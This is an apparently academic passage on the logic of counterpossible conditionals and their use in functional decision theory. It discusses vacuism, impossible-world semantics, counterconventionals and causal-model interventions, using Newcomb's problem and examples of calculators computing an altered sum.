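Jenny thinks vacuism would leave part of computability theory without a subject. Researchers in that part study a relation called reducibility, which textbooks explain with counterfactuals. Martin Davis, for instance, asks of a problem *P* in his 1958 textbook, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If vacuism were true and reducibility meant what the textbooks suggest, every undecidable problem would be reducible to every other. Researchers would then learn nothing from studying reducibility beyond which problems are decidable. Jenny argues that philosophers should give up their theory of conditionals before they conclude that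 an established science has no subject.

Jenny considers and rejects seven other readings of these conditionals. One is that "if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be" only means that it is impossible for the first to be decidable without the second. But a claim of that kind stays true when one adds to its "if" part, whereas these conditionals can become false. Jenny accepts that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable but arithmetical truth would not. Adding to the "if" part that arithmetical truth is also decidable makes this conditional false. Another reading replaces algorithms with imaginary machines that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such machines could solve some pairs of problems neither of which is reducible to the other, so this reading gives the wrong answers.

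The reading that is hardest for Jenny to answer avoids the impossible supposition. On this reading, researchers mean that some algorithm would solve the halting problem *if someone gave it complete information about which sentences are valid*. It is possible for an algorithm to be given information, and Jenny concedes that this reading picks out the right relation. He objects that students don't learn the subject that way. Hartley Rogers's textbook, from which a generation of mathematicians learned the subject, introduces reducibility with a counterfactual. Rogers then rejects a narrower technical definition because it leaves out cases that ought to count. Readers can follow his reasoning only if they already understand the relation from the counterfactual.

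This is good evidence about how mathematicians learn what reducibility is, but weaker evidence that they need counterpossibles, because the theorems would still hold if they used the technical definition from the start. Still, a vacuist has to explain why students learn the correct relation from a conditional that, on the vacuist's view, is always true. It would be odd to explain their success by saying that people make mistakes about such conditionals.

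Williamson doesn't discuss computability in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, but Jenny adapts an argument from Williamson's earlier work and answers it. The validity problem is necessarily undecidable, so supposing that it is decidable is equivalent, as far as possible worlds go, to supposing that it both is and isn't decidable. Whether arithmetical truth would remain undecidable is much less clear under the contradictory supposition, so perhaps people deny Jenny's second conditional only because they miss the equivalence. Jenny replies that one may swap the two suppositions only if counterfactuals can't distinguish between impossibilities, which is what he and the vacuists disagree about.

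Computability theorists use the same kind of supposition in two ways. To prove that the halting problem is undecidable, they suppose that a machine decides it and derive a contradiction. To compare the halting problem with other problems, they suppose that it is decidable and ask what else would be decidable, and they don't count a contradiction as an answer. This fits Berto and colleagues' view that people keep different things fixed for different purposes. But computability theorists have a precise account of which problems reduce to which, and Jenny uses it to say which worlds are closest. An FDT agent has no comparable account of what else would change if her function had a different output. Jenny also keeps vacuism for outright contradictions, so his semantics wouldn't help an agent whose supposition includes one.

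### What vacuism does to the unchosen option

Schwarz appeals to proofs by contradiction to support his worry that box B would be both empty and full. Mathematicians accept "if *A* were so, *B* would be so" whenever they can derive *B* from *A*, even if *B* is absurd.

To find the expected value of taking both boxes, an agent multiplies $1,001,000 by the probability that box B would be full and $1,000 by the probability that it would be empty, then adds the results. The two probabilities have to add up to 1. With 1% and 99%, the expected value was $11,000. But if vacuism is true and her function in fact outputs "take one", it is certain that the box would be full and also certain that it would be empty, so both probabilities are 1. The total is then $1,002,000, which is more than the two boxes can hold. It is also certain that she would get $5, and certain that she would get nothing. So she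 has no expected value to compare with the $990,000 for taking one box. Williamson makes the general point that an impossible supposition would give every statement and its denial a probability of 1, and he calls giving up the laws of probability to allow this "a fool's bargain".

An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know which supposition is impossible, but that doesn't save the calculation. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and considers the conditional "if my function output 'take both', box B would be full". There are two ways for this to be true:

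- Her function outputs "take one", which makes the "if" part impossible. The probability of this is 50%.
- Her function outputs "take both" and the predictor has made a mistake. The probability of this is 0.5%.

So the conditional has a probability of 50.5%. By the same reasoning, the conditional that the box would be empty has a probability of 50% + 49.5% = 99.5%. The two probabilities sum to 150%. The excess over 100% is always her probability of taking one box, so they sum to 100% only if she is certain to take both.

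Williamson warns against confusing vacuous truth with uselessness. "If Fermat's last theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on his view, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing it, because nobody had established it independently. It would not help an FDT agent to rely only on the counterpossibles that are worth asserting, such as the one about the empty box. The calculation above depends on whether a conditional is true, and a conditional can be certainly true even when it is misleading or pointless to assert.

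She could instead say that FDT doesn't depend on the English word "if". Williamson's arguments are about what English counterfactuals mean, mostly setting aside readings that concern what people know, and a decision theorist may define a different kind of supposition. That is a reasonable answer, but she then has to provide the definition, and Schwarz raises a problem for any attempt. An agent who supposes that her function outputs "take both" must stay certain of elementary arithmetic, or she can't calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic can entail that the function does not output "take both". The agent would then be certain of some statements and certain that something they entail is false, which breaks the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that they could adapt a theorem from Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* to FDT, but Schwarz doubts it because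 the theorem assumes that supposing something leaves an agent's probabilities coherent.

### Discarding the options that lead to contradictions

Only the option that the agent will in fact choose keeps a sensible value, so perhaps she can identify it by ruling out the others. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes that she discard every option that leads to a contradiction. The post takes the idea from logic, where one can show that a system is consistent by finding a single formula it cannot prove.

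The post acknowledges the practical obstacles. Nobody has yet written FDT as a formal system of axioms. Failing to find a proof that a system is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent, and theorems of Gödel and Turing limit what any general test could detect. The post expresses hope that FDT is narrow enough in scope for a test to work anyway.

Even a perfect test, though, would pass whatever the agent's function outputs, however bad. If Newcomb's problem had the extra option of walking away with nothing, an agent whose function outputs "walk away" would have to discard both options that could get her any money. If box B held one dollar instead of a million and her function's output stayed the same, the test would give the same result, because it depends only on which supposition is true, not on what she would gain.

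It doesn't help to reply that the test is for followers of FDT, whose functions don't output foolish acts. FDT recommends the act that comes out best when the options are compared, so someone has to compare them before there is a recommendation for the test to find. But the test was supposed to make up for the lack of a way to compare them.

An agent also cannot use the test in place of the comparison. Suppose her function is "output whichever option survives the test". If it outputs "take one", then "take one" survives and the rule is satisfied, and the same is true of "take both" and "walk away". The rule therefore doesn't tell her which option to choose. If she tries to apply it by first working out what her function outputs, she has to run the test, which requires working out what her function outputs, so she never reaches an answer.

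## Impossible worlds and which of them are closest

Under the closest-world rule, every counterpossible is true because its "if" part holds in no possible world, which leaves no worlds to select. A common response is to keep the rule and add more worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* entry introduces impossible worlds as ways things could not have been, by analogy with possible worlds as ways they could have been. "If *p* were so, *q* would be so" is then true when *q* holds in the closest worlds where *p* holds, possible or not. Berto and colleagues use this rule.

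### How a world can contain one falsehood

*Impossible Worlds* (Nolan 1997) assumes that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. In one such world, which Nolan calls the explosion world, every proposition is true. In another, Hobbes secretly squares the circle and almost everything else is as it actually was. The Hobbes world is far more like ours than the explosion world is, so Nolan can say that if Hobbes had succeeded, sick children in South America would not have cared, and can deny that everything would have been true.

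On this view, a world is something like a list of statements, so the falsehood doesn't spread. A list can include "6288 + 1048 = 7337" and leave out what follows from it, much as a novel with an inconsistent plot doesn't contain every sentence in the language. David Lewis could not accept this, since he thought other worlds were as real as ours and that a world with blue swans literally had blue swans in it. On his view, if something in another world were both a swan and not a swan, a contradiction would be true. But most philosophers who use possible worlds take them to be representations, and a representation of a round square table doesn't have to be round or square.

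Nolan also keeps classical logic. An argument is still valid if its conclusion is true in every possible world where its premises are true, and impossible worlds matter only for evaluating "if". For example, Nolan accepts that a contradiction about a distant electron, that it both has and lacks a negative charge, entails by explosion that all Australians vote for the Greens. But he denies that they all *would* vote for the Greens if there were such an electron, because nobody would know about it.

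Nolan argues against adopting a weaker logic that holds in the impossible worlds too, because people can suppose the failure of any rule they like. For example, there is an impossible world where "*A* and *B*" is true but *A* is not. A logic that held in every impossible world would therefore have hardly any rules.

This freedom makes it harder to reason under a supposition. Nolan imagines that only two things were the case, that there was a red rose and that there was a red apple. There would then be a red rose and there would be a red apple, but it would not be the case that some flower was the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third thing. He is drawn to the view that no distinctive rule for "if" holds for every supposition. He thinks people can usually reason as normal in practice, because the closest impossible worlds are mostly well behaved, with "the odd isolated glitch".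 For example, if he proved that π was rational and became rich as a result, he would own more than five dollars.

An FDT agent therefore can't simply deduce what an accurate model of her would do. Supposing that *d*(*x*) is "take both" doesn't by itself imply that the predictor's model yields "take both". She has to judge that the model yields this output in the closest worlds where the supposition holds.

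Nolan is confident about such judgements when somebody has already developed the alternative. His example is set theory's axiom of foundation, which rules out, among other things, sets that are members of themselves. If the axiom were false, some set would break it, but 1 would still not equal 2. Set theorists know a good deal about what would change because they have studied theories without the axiom, but an FDT agent has no such theory to draw on.

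### Are possible worlds always closer?

Nolan tentatively adds the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world. This would explain why impossible worlds don't interfere with ordinary counterfactuals. For example, someone who says that he couldn't walk if he had no legs isn't considering worlds where he both has legs and doesn't.

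The condition also implies a principle that Kocurek and Jerzak state separately in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*: if *p* is possible and *q* is necessary, then *q* would be true if *p* were true. This is awkward for FDT. Suppose an agent's function *d* outputs "take one" on input *x*. She could have taken both boxes, perhaps because she might have had a different function. But *d*(*x*) is necessarily "take one", so it would still have been "take one" if she had taken both boxes.

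Nolan's condition breaks the connection between an agent and her predictor, as the example of the two calculators shows. Suppose the calculator in Paris showed 7337 for 6288 + 1048. This happens in some possible worlds, because calculators can break. The condition makes those worlds closer than any world where the calculator works and the sum is different, so the calculator in Tokyo would still show 7336. FDT requires that both would show 7337.

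A defender of FDT can avoid this by having the agent suppose instead that *d*(*x*) is "take both". That supposition holds in no possible world. Nolan's condition then has no effect, because it doesn't rank impossible worlds against one another.

Kocurek notes that FDT still conflicts with the condition, because of a further assumption it seems to need. The agent has to be certain that if her decision function output "take both", it would still be *d*. Yet there are possible worlds where she has some other function that outputs "take both". If possible worlds always come first, those are the worlds she should consider, and she computes *d* in none of them. (Some critics think she should consider exactly those worlds, but that is a different theory from the one Yudkowsky and Soares state.)

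The conflict doesn't refute FDT, because Nolan offers the condition only as a conjecture about how people judge similarity and doubts that they always follow it. He imagines that experts come to prefer intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "*p* or not *p*" for every *p*, and that it leads them to technological advances they could not otherwise have made. Someone who thinks classical logic is necessarily correct might still be inclined to say that intuitionistic logic would be correct in that case. If so, she is treating a mildly impossible world as closer than a possible one where all that success rests on a mistake.

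So an FDT agent could reject the condition in some cases, but not in all. If a colleague's calculator showed 7337, she should expect it to be broken and shouldn't expect every other calculator to show the same number. She needs some way to tell when a supposition about a machine is really about the mathematics.

### Three worlds with a false sum

Nolan's rule doesn't require the closest worlds with a false sum to be coherent, so whether they are depends on which worlds are closest. There are at least three plausible candidates for the closest worlds in which 6288 + 1048 is 7337.

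In the first, the only error is that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 and not 7336. The general rule *a* + S(*b*) = S(*a* + *b*) is still true, and 6288 + 1047 is still 7335. This is incoherent in the usual sense, because the rule and the second sum entail that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. It avoids explosion only because an impossible world need not contain everything its statements entail. Writing an exception into the rule would make the world coherent, but either way an agent can't safely calculate there, because a calculation that uses the false sum may give a different answer from one that avoids it.

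The second candidate is the world where every sum is one higher than usual. It is coherent, but it differs from ours in every sum, so it is hard to see why it should be the closest.

The third is a world whose logic tolerates contradictions, such as Priest's model in which the numbers merge from 7336 onwards. They all have to merge because, if 7336 and 7337 are the same number, adding one to each makes 7337 and 7338 the same too, and so on. If we call the merged number *M*, then *M* + 1 = *M* and *M* × 2 = *M*.

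An equation in this model is true if the numbers on its two sides have an ordinary number in common, and false if one can pick a different ordinary number from each side. The number 4 contains only the ordinary number 4, so 2 + 2 = 4 is true and not false. But *M* contains both 7336 and 7337, so *M* = *M* is both true and false. As a result, so are "6288 + 1048 = 7337", "6288 + 1048 = 7336", and even "7336 = 7336".

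The truths of ordinary arithmetic stay true in these models because merging numbers can give an equation a second truth value but never removes the one it had. The same goes for longer statements, because "not" swaps true and false, while "*A* and *B*" is true when both parts are true and false when either part is false. Explosion fails because "7336 = 7337" is both true and false while "0 = 1" is only false.

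Unlike arithmetic modulo 10, this arithmetic makes 6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336 true. But it also keeps 6288 + 1048 = 7336 true, so an FDT agent still can't use it to suppose one output instead of the other. The effect on her money would be worse than with the false sum. If she numbers her two acts 1 and 2, supposing that *d*(*x*) has the other value makes 1 and 2 the same number, so the merging starts at 1 and every positive whole number of dollars is the same amount.

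| | One isolated error | Every sum one higher | Numbers merged from 7336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 1048 = 7337 | true | true | true and false |
| 6288 + 1048 = 7336 | false | false | true and false |
| 8 + 8 = 16 | true | false | true |
| 0 = 1 | false | false | false |
| Calculator display | 7336 | 8557 | 7336 |

The last row is for a calculator that adds column by column, with circuits that match the sums of single digits in its own world. In our world, it adds 8 + 8 to get 16, writes 6 and carries 1. Then 8 + 4 + 1 is 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. The last two columns give 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and 6 + 1 = 7, so the display shows 7336.

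With one isolated error, all of these small sums stay the same, so the display still shows 7336. It also shows 7336 if the numbers merge from 7336 onward, because the digits are too small to be affected. If every sum is one higher, 8 + 8 is 17, so the calculator writes 7 and carries 1. The next column gives 8 + 4 = 13 and then 13 + 1 = 15, the third gives 2 + 0 = 3 and then 3 + 1 = 5, and the last gives 6 + 1 = 8, so the display shows 8557.

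None of these worlds has a calculator that shows 7337. To get one, we would have to keep the connection between a working calculator and the correct total but give up the one between its circuits and the sums of single digits. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want this, because they define subjunctive dependence as a relation between a machine and the function it computes. But the machine also computes the sums of single digits. An agent's decision and an accurate simulation of it likewise consist of many small steps. If the agent changes only her function's final output and leaves every step alone, it is unclear why the simulation should end differently.

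### Bjerring's objection to complete worlds

The isolated error is easiest to accept if a world can leave some things undecided. Some philosophers have instead wanted impossible worlds to be complete, as possible worlds are. Vander Laan (1997) has them correspond to maximal inconsistent classes of propositions in *The Ontology of Impossible Worlds*. A class is maximal if, for every proposition, it includes that proposition or its denial. Bjerring argues in *On Counterpossibles* that such complete worlds give the wrong verdicts.

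He first proves that every complete but inconsistent world has at least one of three faults: it contains a statement and its denial; it contains "*A* and *B*" but also the denial of *A* or of *B*; or it contains *A*, *B* and the denial of "*A* and *B*". A complete world with none of these faults would treat "not" and "and" exactly as classical logic does, so it would be consistent.

Bjerring then asks what would be so if intuitionistic logic were correct and "*A* and *B*" were true. Intuitionistic logic has the usual rules for "and", so *A* and *B* would each be true. He argues that complete worlds can't deliver this verdict without also delivering a wrong one:

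1. The closest worlds where intuitionistic logic is correct are logically impossible, so each contains one of the faults.
2. Suppose a single world is closest, and it contains both *C* and not-*C*. Then if intuitionistic logic were correct and "*A* and *B*" were true, *C* and not-*C* would both be true. But intuitionistic logic does not allow contradictions, so this verdict is wrong.
3. Suppose instead that two worlds tie, one contradictory about *C* and the other about *D*. Neither contradiction holds in both worlds, so the wrong verdict disappears. But "*C* and not-*C* would not both be true" ought to be true, and now it isn't, because they are both true in one of the closest worlds.

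The same thing happens with the two faults that involve "and".

One reply is to allow incomplete worlds, as Nolan does. A world that leaves some statements undecided need not contain any of the faults. Bjerring accepts that this avoids his argument, but he worries that such worlds may explain little. If any set of statements counts as a world, there are worlds where intuitionistic logic is correct and "*A* and *B*" is true but *A* is not. The theory then gives the right verdict only if we stipulate that those worlds are further away, and we could have given that verdict without mentioning worlds.

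Bjerring prefers to sort worlds into families, one for each logic. Each world contains everything that follows from its statements by its family's logic. If a supposition implies that a certain logic is correct, the closest worlds belong to that logic's family. The supposition about intuitionistic logic leads to intuitionistic worlds, where *A* and *B* follow from "*A* and *B*". An intuitionistic world with a contradiction would contain every statement, so it is too remote to matter. Critics of this kind of theory object that, whatever logic the worlds obey, people can suppose that it fails. Bjerring answers that they can then use worlds from another family, including one whose logic has hardly any rules. He presents this as an outline that still needs work.

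Bjerring directs his argument at suppositions that deny classical logic, and he leaves open that complete worlds may be adequate for mathematical suppositions. A complete world where every sum is one higher need not contain any logical fault. But if an agent wants to keep the rules of addition as well as a false sum, a complete world has to break some rule of logic at a definite place. For example, it might contain the general rule for addition but deny the rule's instance for 6288 and 1047, even though the agent never supposed a fault there. If worlds with faults in different places are equally close, she can't say of any of those places that it would be free of faults.

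Bjerring's families don't help her choose, because the supposition that *d*(*x*) is "take both" doesn't specify a logic. He does adopt a version of Nolan's condition, on which the worlds that obey classical logic are closer than all others. This would make worlds with a consistent but altered arithmetic closer than worlds with Priest's. But the condition doesn't rank the many consistent alterations.

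### Keeping the world possible and changing the words

Kocurek and Jerzak think that impossible worlds are unnecessary. They start from an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that anyone who denies a law of classical logic has changed the subject. If somebody uses "or" so that "*A* or *B*" always entails *A*, she is using the word to mean "and", not discovering something surprising about "or". Kocurek and Jerzak agree that something similar happens when people suppose a logical law to be false, but they think conditionals that start from such a supposition are still worth asserting.

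Kocurek and Jerzak compare these conditionals with one from the dispute about Pluto. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" so that a planet must be far more massive than anything else in its orbit, which excluded Pluto. A defender of the change might say that if Pluto were a planet, then Ceres, Eris and many other objects would be planets too. She is keeping the solar system as it is and changing what "planet" means. She doesn't mean that if Pluto had a different orbit, Eris would too. Kocurek and Jerzak call a conditional read this way a counterconventional.

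In their theory, one evaluates a statement at a pair of a possible world and an interpretation of the words. The interpretation assigns a set of worlds to each simple statement and an operation on sets of worlds to each logical word, so "not" might have its classical meaning in one interpretation and an intuitionistic meaning in another. "If *p* were so, *q* would be so" is true when *q* holds at all the closest pairs where *p* holds. Every world in the theory is possible, but a contradiction can still be true at a pair, provided that "and" or "not" has an unusual meaning there.

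Kocurek and Jerzak prove that this yields the same logic as a basic theory with impossible worlds. In a language with simple statements, "not", "and", "or", a material "if", "necessarily", "possibly" and the counterfactual "if", an argument is valid on one theory exactly when it is valid on the other. But in an impossible world, the truth of "*A* and *B*" need not depend on the truth of *A* and *B*, whereas at a pair it always depends on them, by whatever rule the interpretation gives for "and".

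The theories diverge once the language can mention interpretations. It seems wrong to say that if the Liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", were both true and not true, the moon would be made of green cheese. Kocurek and Jerzak agree, because the supposition can change what "and" and "not" mean. But if the speaker adds that the Liar would be both true and not true *according to the classical meanings of those words*, her supposition holds at no pairs. The conditional is then true whatever its "then" part is, as a vacuist would expect. The theories also differ over statements such as "for every *p*, either *p* or not *p*". In *Hyperlogic*, Kocurek reports serious trouble interpreting "for every *p*" when there are logically impossible worlds, and offers a system based on changing interpretations instead.

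Kocurek also uses reinterpretation to answer Schwarz's worry that impossible suppositions would make an agent's probabilities incoherent. Under some supposition, an agent might be certain of both *A* and "not *A*". This breaks the laws of probability only if her "not" has its classical meaning. A theorist can state those laws using a separate, classical "not", and the agent then gives probability 1 to *A* and probability 0 to its classical negation. Her probabilities can therefore be coherent, but this doesn't settle what probability she should give to the box being empty.

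Kocurek and Jerzak allow a supposition to change the world and the meanings of words together. Reinterpretation may therefore be more promising for Newcomb's problem than it first looks, even though changing only what "+" or "take both" means doesn't move any money. They suggest, for example, that if Pluto were a planet, astronomers would struggle to keep track of all the planets. This requires a broader meaning for "planet" and a world where astronomers have adopted it, because real astronomers are not struggling.

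An FDT agent could try the same thing. She could let "*d*" stand for a different function, one that outputs "take both", and consider a possible world where she computes that function and the predictor has modelled it. Box B would probably be empty there, as she wants. But the change of words now adds very little, because the result comes entirely from choosing a possible world where she has a different decision function, and she could have described that world in ordinary language. She could also have paired the new meaning of "*d*" with the actual world, where she still computes the old function and box B is full. Kocurek and Jerzak let context determine which pairs are closest.

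*Counterparts and Counterpossibles* (Hicks, 2022) also offers a theory that avoids impossible worlds. Hicks discusses the claim that if water were a continuous, incompressible medium, it would behave as the Navier–Stokes equations describe. Real water consists of molecules and, on a common view, could not have been continuous. Hicks therefore considers a possible world with a continuous fluid, which he counts as water's counterpart because it behaves so similarly. He warns that this approach doesn't obviously extend to mathematics, since his examples concern how things in the world depend on one another. If it were applied to *d* anyway, similarity might suggest that the counterpart is a function that differs from *d* in only one output, but this wouldn't settle whether the predictor had modelled that function.

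### What the predictor does in the closest world

All of these theories explain when a counterpossible is true given an ordering of worlds or pairs, but an FDT agent also needs the ordering itself. Suppose her function outputs "take one" and she is considering two impossible worlds where it outputs "take both". In the first, the predictor's model also yields "take both", so box B is empty. In the second, the model yields "take one", as it actually did, so box B is full. Nolan's assumption guarantees that there are worlds of both kinds. If the first is closer, taking both boxes would get her $1,000, and if the second is closer, it would get her $1,001,000. His rule for "if" is compatible with either ordering.

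Ordinary judgements of similarity seem to favour the second world. The sick children would not have cared about Hobbes because the impossibility has no effects outside his study. If Nolan proved that π was rational, only mathematics would change, and the basic facts of finance would be the same. An agent who treats Newcomb's problem in the same way supposes that her function has a different output but that the predictor's past and the contents of the box are unchanged, so she takes both boxes. The examples that make impossible worlds attractive depend on limiting the effects of a falsehood. FDT requires the falsehood to affect the predictor and the contents of the box, but not the value of the money inside.

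Her best answer is that these falsehoods stay contained only where nothing connects them to other facts. Bjerring thinks that if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians at the time would have been surprised, and this seems right if he had published his proof. A predictor who has modelled the agent is more like the mathematicians than the children. But the mathematicians would have been surprised because they read the proof, which is an ordinary causal connection. The predictor made her prediction before the agent chose, so the connection has to run from the function to both the choice and the prediction, and a CDT agent will deny that this connection belongs in the ordering.

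A better logic would not resolve this either. Suppose someone found a logic in which a contradiction did not imply everything, and which allowed exactly the inferences about impossible suppositions that people find convincing. The only reason to trust it would be that it matched people's judgements, so it could not be used to decide which judgements to trust when people disagreed, as they do about Newcomb's problem. If it allowed the inference from "my function outputs 'take both'" to "box B is probably empty", someone who takes both boxes would conclude that it was the wrong logic. To answer that objection, its defenders would need an account of what makes such conditionals true, and that account would again include a claim about which worlds are closest.

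Kocurek suspects that no single ordering works in every case and suggests developing different ones for different applications. He adds that artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning to find which orderings earn them the most in a range of typical situations. In repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent who treated the world with the empty box as closer would average $990,000, and one who treated the world with the full box as closer would average $11,000. Training would favour the first ordering because it earned more, whether or not it correctly described what would follow from a false output. Kocurek says that an account of how agents should assess the probability of a counterpossible would be more satisfactory. An agent who had learned from highly accurate predictors would need such an account when she met a predictor with only a rough model of her.

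## Changing one fact in a model and leaving the rest alone

If an agent had a map of which facts depend on which others, she wouldn't need to rank worlds by similarity. She could change one fact on the map, follow the connections that lead out of it and leave everything else as it was. Statisticians routinely do this with causes, using a method that Judea Pearl developed. FDT applies the method to a mathematical fact, the output of the agent's decision function.

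### Interventions on causes

A causal model in Pearl's sense is a system of equations, one for each variable. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, illustrates this with the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking itself is harmless and gives the smoker pleasure worth $1,000. The equations then have this form:

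- lesion := some function of inherited factors
- smoking := some function of the lesion and other factors
- cancer := some function of the lesion and other factors
- value := some function of smoking and cancer

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the other way round. To work out what would happen if a particular person smoked, one intervenes on the smoking variable:

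1. Delete the equation for smoking.
2. Write "smokes" wherever smoking appears in the other equations.
3. Keep all the background factors as they were, and solve the equations again.

The equation for cancer doesn't include smoking, so her risk of cancer stays the same and she gains $1,000. If we instead learn that a stranger smokes, the equation for smoking is still in place, so the news is evidence that he has the lesion and may get cancer. Pearl writes "do(smoking = yes)" for the intervention, to distinguish it from learning that someone smokes.

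Sjölander identifies the result of an intervention with what David Lewis called the closest possible world. The equations determine what changes, so nobody has to measure closeness. They also guarantee that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) adds an explicit requirement that the equations have exactly one solution after every intervention, whatever the background factors are. In such a model, box B can't be both empty and full.

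### From the act to the decision function

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent intervenes on her act. Her graph has arrows from her predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and another from the prediction to box B. Setting the act cuts the arrow that leads into it, so the probability that the box is full stays the same and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares write her rule as choosing the act *a* with the highest value of

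E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

where V is the value of the outcome, E is its average, and *x* is what she has observed. For FDT, they replace this with

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

where P is the agent's probabilities and G is her graph. FDT(P, G, *x*) is a variable in her model that stands for the output of this very rule when applied to P, G and *x*. This looks circular, but she doesn't need to know the variable's value to have a variable for it, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. Observations also work differently. When a CDT agent observes *y* instead of *x*, she updates her probabilities on *y*. An FDT agent intervenes on a different variable, FDT(P, G, *y*).

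Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a general operator that would have made the graph unnecessary, but they couldn't define it. Pearl's operator can only set variables already in a graph, whereas theirs, written "true", would take any mathematical sentence and update the agent's probabilities to describe what would be so if the sentence held. The agent could then choose the *a* with the highest value of E(V | true(FDT(P, *x*) = *a*)). They mention that some functional decision theorists hope to update on the false sentence as evidence, but nobody had defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore take the graph as given, just as CDT does with a causal graph.

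For Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from the function's output to the act and to the prediction. Another arrow leads to the prediction from a variable for whether the predictor is accurate this time, which has a probability of 99%. The agent sets the output to each option in turn and works forward:

| Variable | Output set to "take one" | Output set to "take both" |
|---|---|---|
| Act | takes one | takes both |
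| Prediction | "take one", 99% likely | "take both", 99% likely |
| Box B | full, 99% likely | full, 1% likely |
| Payoff if box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff if box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Expected payoff | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The expected payoffs match an evidential agent's. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her one-boxing at one point, but 99% of a million is $990,000.)

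If her function in fact outputs "take one", the first column only describes what happens, because setting a variable to its actual value changes nothing. Only the second column contains false mathematics. She can fill it in even if she is certain that she will take one box. An evidential agent with the same certainty can't, because she would have to update on something she gives zero probability.

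The result depends heavily on the arrow from the function's output to the prediction. Without it, the same formula leaves the probability of a full box unchanged and recommends taking both boxes. Someone who takes both boxes can therefore accept the formula but reject the graph.

### Setting a sum to 7337

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent's model must contain variables for the values of mathematical functions, and one of their examples is a variable for 6288 + 1048. Suppose arrows lead from this variable to the calculators in Paris and Tokyo, and another leads from the Paris calculator to the scribe who copies down its display. The agent also has the rules of addition and some other sums on file. She can intervene on the Paris display or on the sum itself:

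| | No intervention | Paris display set to 7337 | Sum set to 7337 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | 7336 | 7337 |
| Paris display | 7336 | 7337 | 7337 |
| Scribe's note | 7336 | 7337 | 7337 |
| Tokyo display | 7336 | 7336 | 7337 |
| 6288 + 1047 | 7335 | 7335 | 7335 |
| Rules of addition | as usual | as usual | as usual |

Setting the display of the Paris calculator represents a fault in that calculator, while setting the sum changes both calculators together, as functional decision theory (FDT) requires. On a graph, these two suppositions are interventions on different variables, but an agent who ranks impossible worlds by similarity has trouble separating them.

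The last column becomes inconsistent if the agent adds everything that follows from it. The rules of addition and 6288 + 1047 = 7335 imply that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Since the column gives 7337 for that sum, she can derive 7336 = 7337, then 0 = 1, and then any statement, including that the Tokyo display shows 5. But if she only follows arrows, she never takes those steps. Her intervention removed any arrow from the rules of addition to the sum, and the only arrow into the Tokyo display gives it the value 7337.

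She can also still use ordinary arithmetic to calculate her average payoffs, because the altered sum is an entry in her model and she doesn't calculate with it. This avoids a problem with inconsistent arithmetics that merge large numbers, in which $990,000 and $11,000 become the same amount.

This is a good way to understand Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. They add that such notes may be "quite representationally thin". A note contains only what somebody wrote down and whatever the arrows add, whereas a world, as philosophers usually think of it, settles every question, or at least contains everything that follows from its contents.

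In response to the dilemma, the agent keeps the rest of arithmetic and accepts that a contradiction follows. She can even accept explosion. But she denies the claim in step 4 that box B *would* therefore be both empty and full, because her hypothetical doesn't include everything that follows from the statements in it. The arrows also answer step 5, the claim that nothing in arithmetic determines where to stop a change, by providing a stopping point from outside arithmetic.

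People seem to reason this way about open questions in mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P were equal to NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. They think this conditional would still seem right after a proof that P is not equal to NP, even though any consequence would then follow from the supposition by explosion. A thin model with an arrow from P = NP to the security of encryption would explain why.

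A thin model gives poor answers to questions its maker didn't have in mind. If the agent asks what 6288 + 1049 would be, her model gives 7337, the same value it gives for 6288 + 1048, because nobody drew an arrow between the two sums. She can't learn from that answer what would follow from a different sum. The missing arrow does no harm if she only cares about the calculators, but she needs some reason to think that the arrows she relies on are correct.

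### Cicadas, honeybees and altered mathematics

Baron and colleagues use the same surgery to explain physical facts with mathematical ones. Their model of why some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years has twenty statements, each valued 1 for true or 0 for false. A statement that depends on others takes the lowest of their values, so it is true only if they all are. One statement is that 13 and 17 share no factors with 2 and 3, the cycle lengths of two predators. It depends on three others: that 13 is prime, that 17 is prime, and a rule that primes share no factors with other numbers.

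When Baron and colleagues set the statement about shared factors to 0 and follow the arrows forward, the cicadas no longer evolve 13-year and 17-year cycles. The three statements upstream of it keep the value 1. In the altered model, 13 and 17 are prime and primes share no factors with other numbers, yet it is false that 13 and 17 share no factors with 2 and 3. This contradiction causes no problem because the intervention deleted the equation that connected those statements. They point out that the procedure is the same for a physical change, such as removing the predator that emerges every two years.

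When they suppose that 13 is 2 × 6, they contain contradictions differently, by keeping less of arithmetic fixed. This removes a contradiction, while cutting an equation may leave one in the model with no arrow leading to it. An FDT agent who sets the value of a sum and keeps the axioms relies on cutting an equation to contain any contradiction.

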